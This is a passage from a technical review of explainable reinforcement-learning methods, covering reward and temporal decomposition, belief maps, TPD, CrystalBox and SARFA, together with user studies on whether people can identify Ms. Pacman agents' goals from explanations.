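A user can tell them apart by simulation, because each simulated run contains a whole sequence of rewards. *TalkToAgent* splits Q-values over time by running the agent forward in a simulator, without retraining it. A user could run many simulations and count how often the agent receives no reward. But this requires an accurate simulator, which may not exist for a real machine.

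### Rewards beyond the list

The bar charts show 40 steps and leave out later rewards, which can make up most of the Q-value. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects the same reward at every step forever, the first 40 steps account for only 33% of its Q-value. If each reward is at most 1, the bars for this agent can contribute at most about 33 to the Q-value, while the later rewards can contribute up to 67.

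This matters most when someone compares two actions. The Seaquest forecasts become similar after a few steps, and Towers and colleagues conclude that the choice has no long-term effect on the expected rewards. That conclusion holds only for the 40 steps on the chart. If one of the actions tends to leave the submarine short of oxygen 60 steps later, the difference will appear only in the remainder. Adding the remainder to the chart as an extra bar would reveal such cases, but not their causes.

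Danger is also hard to see within the 40 steps. Losing a life in Ms. Pacman carries no penalty in the normal score, so an agent that expects to die soon expects fewer rewards afterwards. On the chart, that can look the same as walking through an empty part of the maze.

When rewards are rare, the entries for the separate steps may all be zero. The agent that chose a key over a coin expected to open a chest four steps later, with a discounted reward of 6.56. With five separate steps, its list is [0, 0, 0, 0, 6.56, 0], which shows when the agent expects the reward. With only three, the list is [0, 0, 0, 6.56], where the last entry combines all later rewards and so equals the Q-value.

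Towers considers a longer list of 100 steps, but expects noise in the estimates to make so many small values hard to interpret. If each entry covered five steps, 40 entries would cover 200 steps, and the remainder's share in the example of constant rewards would fall from 67% to 13%. But every bar would then be vague about timing, even for the next few steps. A natural compromise would be for entries to cover longer periods further into the future. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* represents the future in a similar way, with less precision for more distant events. Towers also suggests training a function that gives the share of the Q-value the agent expects to have collected by any given time, with no fixed limit, but leaves this for future work.

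## What the agent expects to happen: states, events and sources of reward

A TRD chart shows when a Ms. Pacman agent expects a reward, but not whether the reward will come from a pellet or a ghost. Other methods split the prediction by the source of the reward, by the states the agent will pass through, or by events people have named in advance.

### Splitting a Q-value by source

Designers often build a reward from several parts. In a racing game, an agent may gain points for progress and lose points for crashing, and ordinary training adds the two together. If the car swerves, its Q-values don't show whether it was taking a shorter line or avoiding an obstacle. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the agent each part separately and had it learn one Q-value for each source. These add up to the ordinary Q-value:

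$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ counts only the future rewards from source $c$. The table shows invented values for the racing car.

| | Progress | Crashes | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Drive straight on | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| Difference | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The car swerves to avoid a crash. It gives up 1 point of progress and saves 3 points in expected penalties.

With many sources, the row of differences becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore pick out the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the fewest disadvantages that make every one of those advantages necessary. Suppose a lunar lander fires its main engine instead of doing nothing. The differences are +5 for speed, +4 for distance to the landing pad, +1 for angle, +1 for leg contact, −6 for main fuel and −1 for side fuel. Speed and distance add up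 to 9, which outweighs the total disadvantage of 7. Without distance, only 5 would remain, less than the 6 lost to main fuel alone. The shortened explanation therefore lists only speed, distance and main fuel.

Each source's Q-value must also reflect how the agent will actually behave. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), calculates each source's value as if the agent will do whatever is best for that source. Suppose the next state has two exits that both end the game, with gold worth 10 on the left and treasure worth 15 on the right. Ignoring discounting, HRA predicts 10 from gold and 15 from treasure, although the agent can collect only one. Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the action with the highest total, going right, and use it for both sources, which gives 0 from gold and 15 from treasure. They proved that with a table of Q-values this rule converges to the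 best policy and to the correct value for each source.

The error matters in practice. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its separate Q-values showed that it did this because it expected to fetch some gold before taking the treasure, whereas taking the treasure at once would end the game. In a lunar landing simulator, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that even their well-trained agents decided almost entirely by "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly affected the agents' choices, even close to the ground. These case studies by experts show that separating the Q-values can expose faults, but they don't show that other people would find them.

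*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method from agents that act on Q-values to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a value estimate.

### A test of reward bars with 286 people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) presented the separate Q-values as "reward bars", one for each source of reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested such bars together with HIGHLIGHTS summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. After screening, 127 participants remained for a highway simulator and 159 for Pacman.

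The agents differed in their rewards. One highway agent earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants saw eight moments from each highway agent or five from each Pacman agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Two groups watched these moments as short videos, and two saw still images with reward bars. For each pair of reward sources, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference.

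The bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy over random clips only in Pacman, and it added no significant overall benefit when people also had the bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that combining the two helps when an agent's preferences are close.

| Share of correct answers | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random states with bars | HIGHLIGHTS states with bars |
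|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway agent that slightly preferred speed to changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent that slightly preferred ghosts to pellets | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The margins of error for 44% and 55% overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. In Pacman, no group did better than random guessing among the three possible answers.

The test also favoured the bars because participants had to say which source mattered most to the agent, and the bars show almost exactly that, as the researchers acknowledge. For Pacman, the researchers had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, so the bars contained some of the evidence for those answers. Because the agents were trained with HRA, the bars show the numbers that each agent added up to choose its action, but these may be poor forecasts of the rewards it would collect.

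People did not notice how much the bars helped them. In the highway environment, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups. In Pacman, the two groups with bars and the group with HIGHLIGHTS clips but no bars gave nearly identical ratings, although the groups with bars answered more accurately.

### The future states behind a Q-value

A bar can show how much reward an agent expects from treasure, but not how the agent will get there. Saulières counts 16 works that explain decisions by the states an agent expects and 10 that use expected rewards. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record the expected states while the agent learns.

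For each state and action, their method keeps a "belief map" $\mathbf H(s,a)$. This lists how many times the agent expects to pass through every other pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, the method updates the map in the same way, but with a count in place of the reward:

$$\mathbf H(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf 1_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf H(s',a') - \mathbf H(s,a)\right)$$

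Here α is the learning rate, $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and $a'$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$.

Suppose the agent that chose a key over a coin has a discount factor of 0.9. Its map for taking the key has 1 for that action, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for the three steps of walking, and 0.656 for opening the chest. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 0.656 × 10, or 6.56, which is the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the Q-value for tables that start at zero. The map and the Q-value match at the start, and each update moves both by the same fraction towards targets that also match. The proof doesn't cover deep networks because they start with random weights.

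Could someone recover the map from an agent that has already finished training? Yau and colleagues prove that no method can do this in general, using a game of two moves:

1. From the start, going up leads to one room and going down leads to another. Neither move earns anything.
2. Each room has one exit worth 2 and one worth 1, and both end the game.
3. A trained agent will take the exit worth 2 in either room. Without discounting, both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2.
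4. The start has a state value of 2 whether the agent means to go up or down, so nobody can infer its route from that value.

One counterexample is enough to show that no method always works, but the proof depends on a tie between policies and on having access only to the values. Someone with a simulator can run the trained agent and watch where it goes.

A simulation shows what will happen, though, and the agent may have learned to expect something else. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. When the agent held 7 against a dealer's 5, it overestimated the risk of eventually going over 21 if it drew a card, so it tended to stop drawing too early. Its belief map showed this mistake, while a simulation with randomly dealt cards would have shown only the true odds.

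Belief maps grow quickly with the number of states and actions. A simple taxi game with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 state-action pairs, and each pair needs a map with 3,000 entries, for a total of nine million numbers. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown such methods to work in complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of states. The maps also lose the order of events, so when the taxi has to fetch a passenger and come back, its outward and return routes overlap on the map.

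### Expected future outcomes

Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) keeps the order and replaces states with quantities that people choose. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues introduced it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* in 2025. The user first defines an outcome function $o$, which gives a number to every step the agent could take. The expected future outcome is the average of that number $h$ steps ahead:

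$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\,o_h \mid S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a\,\right]$$

Here $o_h$ is the outcome $h$ steps from now, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy π afterwards. If $o$ is the reward, the result is a forecast of rewards much like TRD's. If $o$ is 1 when a certain event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average is the probability of the event at that step. An explanation lists these predictions for each step up to a limit (30 in the experiments).

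TPD learns the predictions through running totals. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of outcomes over the next $h$ steps, counting the present one. The total splits into the outcome of the present step and the outcomes of the $h-1$ steps after it. Those later steps begin in the next state, where the agent follows its policy, so their sum is the shorter total for that state:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \mathbb E\left[\,o_0 + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s_1,a_1)\,\right], \qquad Q_0(s,a) = 0$$

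This gives the learning rule. After each step, the algorithm moves every total a fraction α of the way towards the outcome it has just seen plus the next state's shorter total:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow Q_h(s,a) + \alpha\left(o + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a') - Q_h(s,a)\right)$$

The action $a'$ is the one the policy would choose in $s'$. Subtracting neighbouring totals and removing the discount then gives the prediction for a single step:

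$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

The rule comes from De Asis and colleagues. Since TPD explains a single finished policy, the subtraction never mixes outcomes from different policies.

### A taxi one square from its passenger

Suppose a taxi is one square away from a passenger. Traffic delays it 10% of the time, and it picks up the passenger one step after it arrives. The outcome is the pickup, and there is no discounting.

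The total for one step is 0, because the taxi can't pick anyone up from where it is. For two steps, the taxi has a 90% chance of arriving in time, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. For three steps, a taxi that gets stuck has another chance, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. The table shows the differences between these totals, and the same differences for a taxi that first waits one step.

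| Probability of a pickup | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Waiting first | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

TPD can learn the second row even though the policy would never wait. Its training data only has to include the first action occasionally, because the rule takes every later action from the policy. A taxi that sometimes waits while exploring therefore provides enough data for a contrastive explanation. TRD learns one-step predictions directly from such data by shifting the next state's list along, although Ruggeri and colleagues say this can't be done. With tables that start at zero and a single learning rate, the two rules give identical predictions.

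Event probabilities can also be converted into an expected reward if the listed events cover every possibility, never overlap and each have a fixed reward. The expected reward is then the sum of each event's probability times its reward. With 10 points for a pickup and −1 for a move, the taxi that drives on expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1, or 8.9, at the next step. An expected reward can't be converted back into event probabilities, so separate probabilities for pellets and ghosts would answer the question that a TRD chart leaves open in Ms. Pacman.

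If an event can happen at most once, such as a pickup, the sum of its probabilities over different steps is the chance that it happens by a certain time. Refuelling may take several steps, so its sum is the expected number of refuelling steps.

### Fuel, traffic and an unexpected risk

Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a taxi game with added fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and fails 10% of the time. The taxi earns 10 for picking up its passenger and 20 for dropping them off, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. They trained a policy by Q-learning for 500,000 steps. They then kept the policy fixed and trained a separate explainer for each of six events, for 5 million steps each. Only the explainers need this extra training, although *TalkToAgent* lists TPD among methods that require retraining the agent.

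One comparison changed only the fuel level. With 10 units, the explainers predicted a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted refuelling between steps 4 and 12, and no pickup before step 18. The policy had evidently learned that 10 units are just enough. There was still some chance of refuelling with 10 units, because the taxi turns back if it meets traffic early.

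In another state, the researchers compared the policy's choice, driving south, with driving east. If the taxi drove south, it would most likely collect its passenger at step 2 and finish at step 7, but it had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it drove east, it would refuel first, but the forecasts showed a similar risk and a longer trip. An operator who saw only that the agent preferred south could easily have assumed that south was safe.

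The game is small enough to calculate the true probabilities exactly, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the predictions against them. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with the root mean squared error as the typical error.

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
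| Drop-off | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 1.3 | 23 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Moving | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

They conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy. The typical errors are small, but the average includes many steps at which an event is nearly impossible and easy to predict. The largest errors are mostly in predictions for actions the policy wouldn't choose, and contrastive explanations depend on those predictions.

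Ruggeri and colleagues also prove that the totals converge to the right values when the algorithm uses a table. The proof starts with the shortest total and proceeds to the longest. It assumes that the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its learning rate over time. The paper lists a single learning rate of 0.1 for its experiments, and a constant rate doesn't meet the learning rate condition. The paper doesn't test whether the method works with deep networks or whether its charts help people.

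### CrystalBox: forecasts for a controller that must not change

Engineers who run computer networks can't accept an explanation method that makes a controller worse. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) therefore uses a neural network separate from the controller to predict the return from each source of reward. One of the controllers it explains sets the picture quality of streamed video, and is rewarded for high quality and penalized for changes in quality and for stalling.

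Future network conditions are hard to model, but engineers have recordings of past ones. CrystalBox replays these recordings in a simulator, lets the finished controller act, and adds up the discounted rewards from each source. The separate neural network learns to predict these sums from the state and the action. Some replays begin with an action the controller wouldn't have chosen, so the predictions cover alternatives too. This is consistent with the proof by Yau and colleagues because the information comes from new runs, not from the controller's value estimates.

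In one example, the controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked almost the same. LIME, a method that identifies influential inputs, highlighted the same inputs in both states. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling only in the first state.

Patel and colleagues compared CrystalBox with two methods that estimate the sums by simulating a few possible futures. On new recordings, CrystalBox had the lowest error for every source, both for video and for a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data. This held for both chosen and alternative actions. CrystalBox answered in under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250. It also predicted most long stalls with few false alarms, whereas the simulations predicted none. For large changes in quality, the simulations caught more cases but raised more false alarms.

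The comparison shows that CrystalBox beats these two alternatives, but not how accurate it is in absolute terms. The researchers had to measure errors against the results of sampled runs, so even a perfect forecast of the average would have shown some error. CrystalBox also relies on rewards at every step. Where rewards are rare, as in chess, the sums of future rewards vary so much that a network would need far more examples to learn to predict them.

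Patel and colleagues also tried training a controller and its explainer together. Giving more weight to the controller made the explainer worse, and giving more weight to the explainer harmed the controller without improving the forecasts.

### Choosing between the methods

The table includes TRD and *TalkToAgent*. In *TalkToAgent*, a language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it outputs the reward from each source separately, and a simulator then supplies the timing.

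| Method | What will happen? | When? | From which source? | Needs from the environment | Agent retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | No | No | Yes | A reward in separate parts | Yes |
| Belief maps | Yes, as states | No | Only by state | A small number of states | Yes |
| TRD | No | Yes | No | Nothing extra | Yes |
| TPD | Yes, as events | Yes | Yes, if each event has a fixed reward | Named events and more experience, including unusual actions | No |
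| CrystalBox | No | No | Yes | A simulator, recordings and a reward in separate parts | No |
| *TalkToAgent* | Yes, as a simulated future | Yes | Yes | A simulator and the reward function's code | No |

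## Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

A forecast or a reward bar helps only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion about the agent. Researchers seldom check this. Only 14 of the 43 papers Towers reviewed included a study with people, and Towers and colleagues cite another review in which 16 of 74 papers did. Some of these studies, including Towers's own survey of 26 students, asked people only for their opinions of the explanations.

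### Liking, feeling sure and being right

Suppose a clip shows a Pacman agent heading straight for a ghost. A viewer may find the clip clear and feel certain that the agent hunts ghosts, when the designer actually rewarded it for losing lives. Liking an explanation affects whether people use it, and confidence affects whether they act on it, but acting on it helps only if they have understood it correctly. Confident mistakes are especially harmful because people who feel certain have no reason to check their interpretation.

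In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned against relying on people's own ratings of explanations. Two studies of agents illustrate the problem. Boggess and colleagues tested a new way of summarising a team's behaviour on 20 people. Participants answered questions about how the agents coordinated more accurately with the new summaries than with a separate flowchart for each agent, but they showed little preference for the summaries, possibly because flowcharts were familiar. In a StarCraft II study that Towers describes, 120 people predicted an agent's next action best with causal explanations, yet their confidence did not differ significantly between explanations.

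### Tests with a right answer

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure an explanation's "actionability", meaning its ability to affect what people do. They propose tests for two uses of explanations, debugging an agent and working with one.

| Use | Test | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Easy to check | Reveals little about long tasks, and people may guess |
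| Debugging | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure | Needs several agents with different rewards |
| Debugging | Predict the agent's next sub-goal | Informative in long tasks | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Say what change to the scene would alter the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |
| Teams | Complete a task together | Usually easy to score | The team may succeed without the explanation |
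| Teams | Avoid conflicts, such as blocking each other's way | A practical problem | Hard to measure |
| Both | Answer or finish quickly | Easy to measure | Very noisy |

They illustrate the tests with a small game in which an agent controls a soldier and skeletons threaten a villager. Participants might have to say whether the soldier will move north, or whether its goal is to protect the villager, kill skeletons or die quickly. In the team version, a person plays the villager, and the explanation might include a warning that the soldier is about to cross a bridge.

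A test isn't useful for explanations that give away its answer. Asking people to predict an agent's next action is pointless if a caption names that action, as is asking them to identify the agent's goal if the caption states it. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because people may do well by guessing or by looking at the scene.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* measures a change in behaviour directly. In this 2026 study, a robot arm asked people to demonstrate a task, sometimes after explaining which feature of the task its learned reward did not yet specify properly. The researchers then trained a new reward function on each person's demonstrations and scored the movements it selected. They ensured the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests whether people can use a correct explanation, not whether a robot can find the right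 feature by itself.

### Four agents that play the same game

In goal identification tests, people pick an agent's overall goal from a list. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier version in *GANterfactual-RL*, asking people which objects mattered most to three Pacman agents with different rewards. Towers criticizes such studies because the goals can overlap, so two agents may do the same thing for different reasons. For the 2025 study, Towers and colleagues therefore trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman with goals they intended to be distinct.

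| Goal | Reward | When the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat power pellets and ghosts | +1 for each | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

The last goal makes no sense to a normal player. The researchers included it because a developer also needs to recognise behaviour that nobody would expect.

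Participants saw a scene from the game with one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Similar clips:** a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in the past.
- **TRD summary:** a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, with a sentence by a language model.
- **Next action:** a sentence naming the agent's next move.
- **SARFA:** a saliency map for the chosen action.

The first two concern the agent's future, while the other two concern only its present decision.

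### How SARFA chooses what to highlight

Many saliency maps highlight anything that changes an agent's outputs, including objects that make every action look better or worse. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which is designed to highlight only what matters for the action taken. SARFA changes one part of the scene, for example by removing a chess piece or blurring a patch of the screen, and compares the agent's Q-values before and after.

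First, it converts the Q-value of the chosen action $\hat a$ into a share of all the actions' values:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here $s$ is the original scene and $s'$ the changed one, so $\Delta p$ is how much of its share the chosen action loses. SARFA then checks whether the change also altered the balance among the other actions. It measures this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if the balance stayed the same, and combines the two results:

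$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and takes the first. The table shows what happens when the method hides three different objects.

| Effect of hiding the object | New Q-values | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
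| The chosen action gets worse | 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Every action gets worse by the same amount | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another action gets better | 2, 2.5, 1 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

SARFA correctly ignores the second object. The third should also score low, because it affects the value of an action the agent didn't take, but here the penalty is tiny.

The chess experiment that Towers recounts, in which one kind of saliency map made players worse, was a test of SARFA. The 40 players solved 72.41% of their puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.67% with no map, and 40.84% and 24.60% with two older kinds of map. The two lowest figures may contain an error, because the text describes the method with the lowest score as slightly better than no map. The SARFA maps also worked partly as hints, because they highlighted the pieces behind a strong chess program's own move, which in a puzzle is usually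 the solution. This helps someone find a good move, which is a different task from revealing an agent's purpose.

### 1,600 answers

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online in North America and the UK, all native English speakers with at least a high school education. Each received £5 for a survey that took a median of about 14 minutes. Anyone who failed both opening comprehension questions had to leave.

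The researchers used software to select 20 scenes that differed from one another and in which the choice of action mattered. They paired every scene with all four agents, so participants could infer little about an agent's goal from the scene alone. With four kinds of explanation, this made 320 questions. Each participant answered 16 of them, four for each kind of explanation, and five people answered every question. The next table shows the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100, and the overall accuracy. Guessing would give 25%.

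| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat power pellets and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| TRD summary | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| SARFA | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

Only people shown the clips clearly did better than guessing for every goal. With clips, 44 people identified at least three of their four agents correctly, compared with nine for TRD summaries, eight for the next action and five for SARFA. About five would have done so by guessing.

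Viewers' mistakes with the clips are understandable. For the agent that ate dots, slightly more viewers chose "power pellets and ghosts" (46) than the right answer (41). An agent has to eat dots on its way to a power pellet, so the two goals can look alike for several seconds. Another 28 viewers chose "power pellets and ghosts" for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, perhaps because running into a ghost looks like hunting one. Viewers of clips gave that answer 153 times out of 400, so the high score of 69 for the agent that did have that goal partly reflects how often people guessed it.

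TRD summaries worked best for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy for the other three was about 30%. The researchers infer that people noticed the minus sign but couldn't use the size or timing of the rewards. Judging by the scores, many people probably missed the sign too. Someone who knew only that negative rewards meant "lose a life", and otherwise guessed among the other three goals, would get every question about that agent right and a third of the others, or 50% overall.

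When people read only the next action, they did best on the agent trained to survive, but they also answered "survive" 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive. According to the thesis, some agents with different goals would make the same move in nine of the 20 scenes, so even a perfect reasoner could not have used the move alone to tell them apart.

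For every goal, the most common answer from people shown SARFA's saliency maps was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, they chose "eat dots" 37 times and the right answer 16 times. A highlighted object might be a target, a threat or something to avoid for now, and the map doesn't distinguish between them. Towers and colleagues conclude that saliency maps work only if the features people think matter for a goal are the ones the network relies on.

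### Confidence was a poor guide

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table combines the two highest levels as "confident" and the two lowest as "unconfident".

| Explanation | Confident answers out of 400 | Correct when confident | Correct when neutral | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 271 | 57% | 49% | 38% |
| TRD summary | 180 | 37% | 33% | 35% |
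| Next action | 220 | 28% | 29% | 33% |
| SARFA | 188 | 24% | 25% | 18% |

Confident answers were more often right than other answers when the explanation was clips, but confidence had very little relation to accuracy with the other explanations. People who knew only the next action were confident more than half the time, and about one in four of those confident answers was right. Across all four kinds of explanation, 38% of confident answers were correct, compared with 31% of the rest.

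The thesis also compares participants with one another, and finds a correlation of 0.159 between their average confidence and their accuracy. Differences in confidence therefore account for about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy, and with 100 people, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. The time people spent predicted accuracy somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.325, or about 11% of the variation. Practice made no clear difference: accuracy was 31.7% on the first question and 30.7% on the last. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they had no opportunity to correct a mistaken reading or lower their confidence.

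*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studied how people judge whether an agent has improved after they give it feedback. People tend to assume that feedback always helps. Side-by-side demonstrations that showed a striking difference between the old and new behaviour countered this assumption and helped people judge the change accurately.

### Were the temporal explanations preferred?

Participants also rated each kind of explanation as a whole, from 1 to 5.

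| Explanation | Confidence in choices | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| TRD summary | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |

TRD summaries came second for accuracy and last on all three scales. People felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the clips, but with the sentences they answered correctly about half as often. One participant "hadn't got a clue" how to read the TRD charts, while another thought they offered a better view into the agent's mind. The 32 people who reported little or no understanding of the TRD summaries got 42% of those questions right, and the 40 who said they mostly or completely understood them got 32%. The groups are small, so this gap could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that feeling informed improved accuracy.

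In the abstract of a June 2025 thesis, Towers writes that "our temporal explanations were preferred" in both user surveys and that, in the second, they were significantly more effective for determining an agent's goal. In the second survey, people did prefer the clips, but they rated the TRD summaries below both of the other methods. The clips were also significantly more effective for determining the goal. TRD summaries clearly beat SARFA at this, but their lead over the next-action sentences is less certain. Even if all the answers were independent, a simple test of 140 correct answers against 115 gives a p-value of about 0.06.

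The October 2025 paper, which Towers and colleagues presented for a workshop at the European AI conference ECAI, gives the same accuracy figures and ratings but draws more cautious conclusions. Its abstract does not mention preference. It reports that only one of the four methods did better than random for the tested goals, that users were generally overconfident, and that their ratings did not correlate with their accuracy. The paper repeats that the link between average confidence and accuracy was very weak but leaves out the figure, 0.159. Its claim about the one successful method needs qualifying. TRD summaries did beat 25% overall, mainly because of the agent with negative rewards.

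### Was it a fair comparison?

The clips had a large natural advantage because a video of an agent eating dots shows the goal being pursued, and viewers need only describe what they see. A TRD chart shows when rewards will come and how large they will be, but viewers have to work out what the agent would be doing to earn them. The sentence that accompanies the chart can't help much because naming the dots or ghosts would give away the answer, though a summary in ordinary use could name them.

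The chart contains enough information for an expert. If the forecasts are accurate, the agent that eats dots should produce a peak every two or three steps, and the agent that seeks power pellets and ghosts should produce only one or two peaks in 40 steps. Surviving should give a steady positive line, and losing a life a steady negative one. A developer who knows the four reward functions could probably tell these patterns apart at a glance. The thesis mentions an expert user in the caption to its table of results but gives no score for one, so the study doesn't show how well TRD works for the people most likely to use it.

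General experience with AI didn't seem to help. The 39 participants with such experience averaged 33.0% over all the questions, and the others averaged 36.2%, though the thesis doesn't report these figures for TRD alone. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that non-experts could interpret and write reward functions as well as they could goals, though they strongly preferred goals, so reward functions are not necessarily too difficult for laypeople. But reading a rule such as "one point per dot" is much easier than inferring it from a chart of 40 predictions.

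In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, however, reward bars worked better than videos of the agent's behaviour, and the bars came close to giving the answer. The difference in results between the two studies therefore probably has less to do with video and text than with how directly each explanation showed what the question asked.

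The 1,600 answers also came from only 100 people, and a careful or careless participant affects all 16 of their answers. People's scores on the clips vary somewhat more than they would if every answer were independent, but this widens the margin of error around 53% only from about five points to about six. Having only one agent per goal is a bigger limitation, because another agent trained to lose a life might behave more or less obviously. Towers and colleagues have also seen their agents make moves that were poor for the agents' goals, which would make any explanation harder to interpret. They regret not checking during the survey that people were paying attention, and not explaining the methods more clearly.

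The study did not test randomly chosen clips of the same agents, which would have helped show why the clips worked. In Ms. Pacman, almost any five seconds of play might reveal that an agent is chasing ghosts, in which case finding a similar moment would add nothing. The 53% therefore supports showing people an agent's behaviour, but it is not evidence that searching for similar situations helps. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) did compare selected examples with random ones. Twenty people chose among four possible objectives after reading four examples of a language model's responses. An algorithm had selected the examples for half of the 400 judgements, and the researchers had drawn them at random for the other half.

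## Do the explanations describe the agent itself, and do they hold in new situations?

People can read an explanation correctly and still get a false picture of the agent. The explanation may have poor faithfulness, meaning that it doesn't match the computation that produced the behaviour. It may also have poor coverage, meaning that it fits the agent well in the recorded situations but shows nothing about how the agent will act elsewhere.

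### From reward forecasts to beliefs

Towers and colleagues treat the forecasts from temporal reward decomposition (TRD) as the agent's beliefs about its future. The argument runs as follows:

1. A Q-value estimates future reward.
2. The forecast rewards add up to the Q-value.
3. The agent chooses its action by comparing Q-values.
4. The forecast therefore shows what the agent expects, and why it acts as it does.

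Step 1 is true because of how training works, although the agent's estimates can be wrong. Such errors don't rule out the word "belief", since people's beliefs can be wrong too. But because of them, a forecast is evidence about the agent and not about the world.

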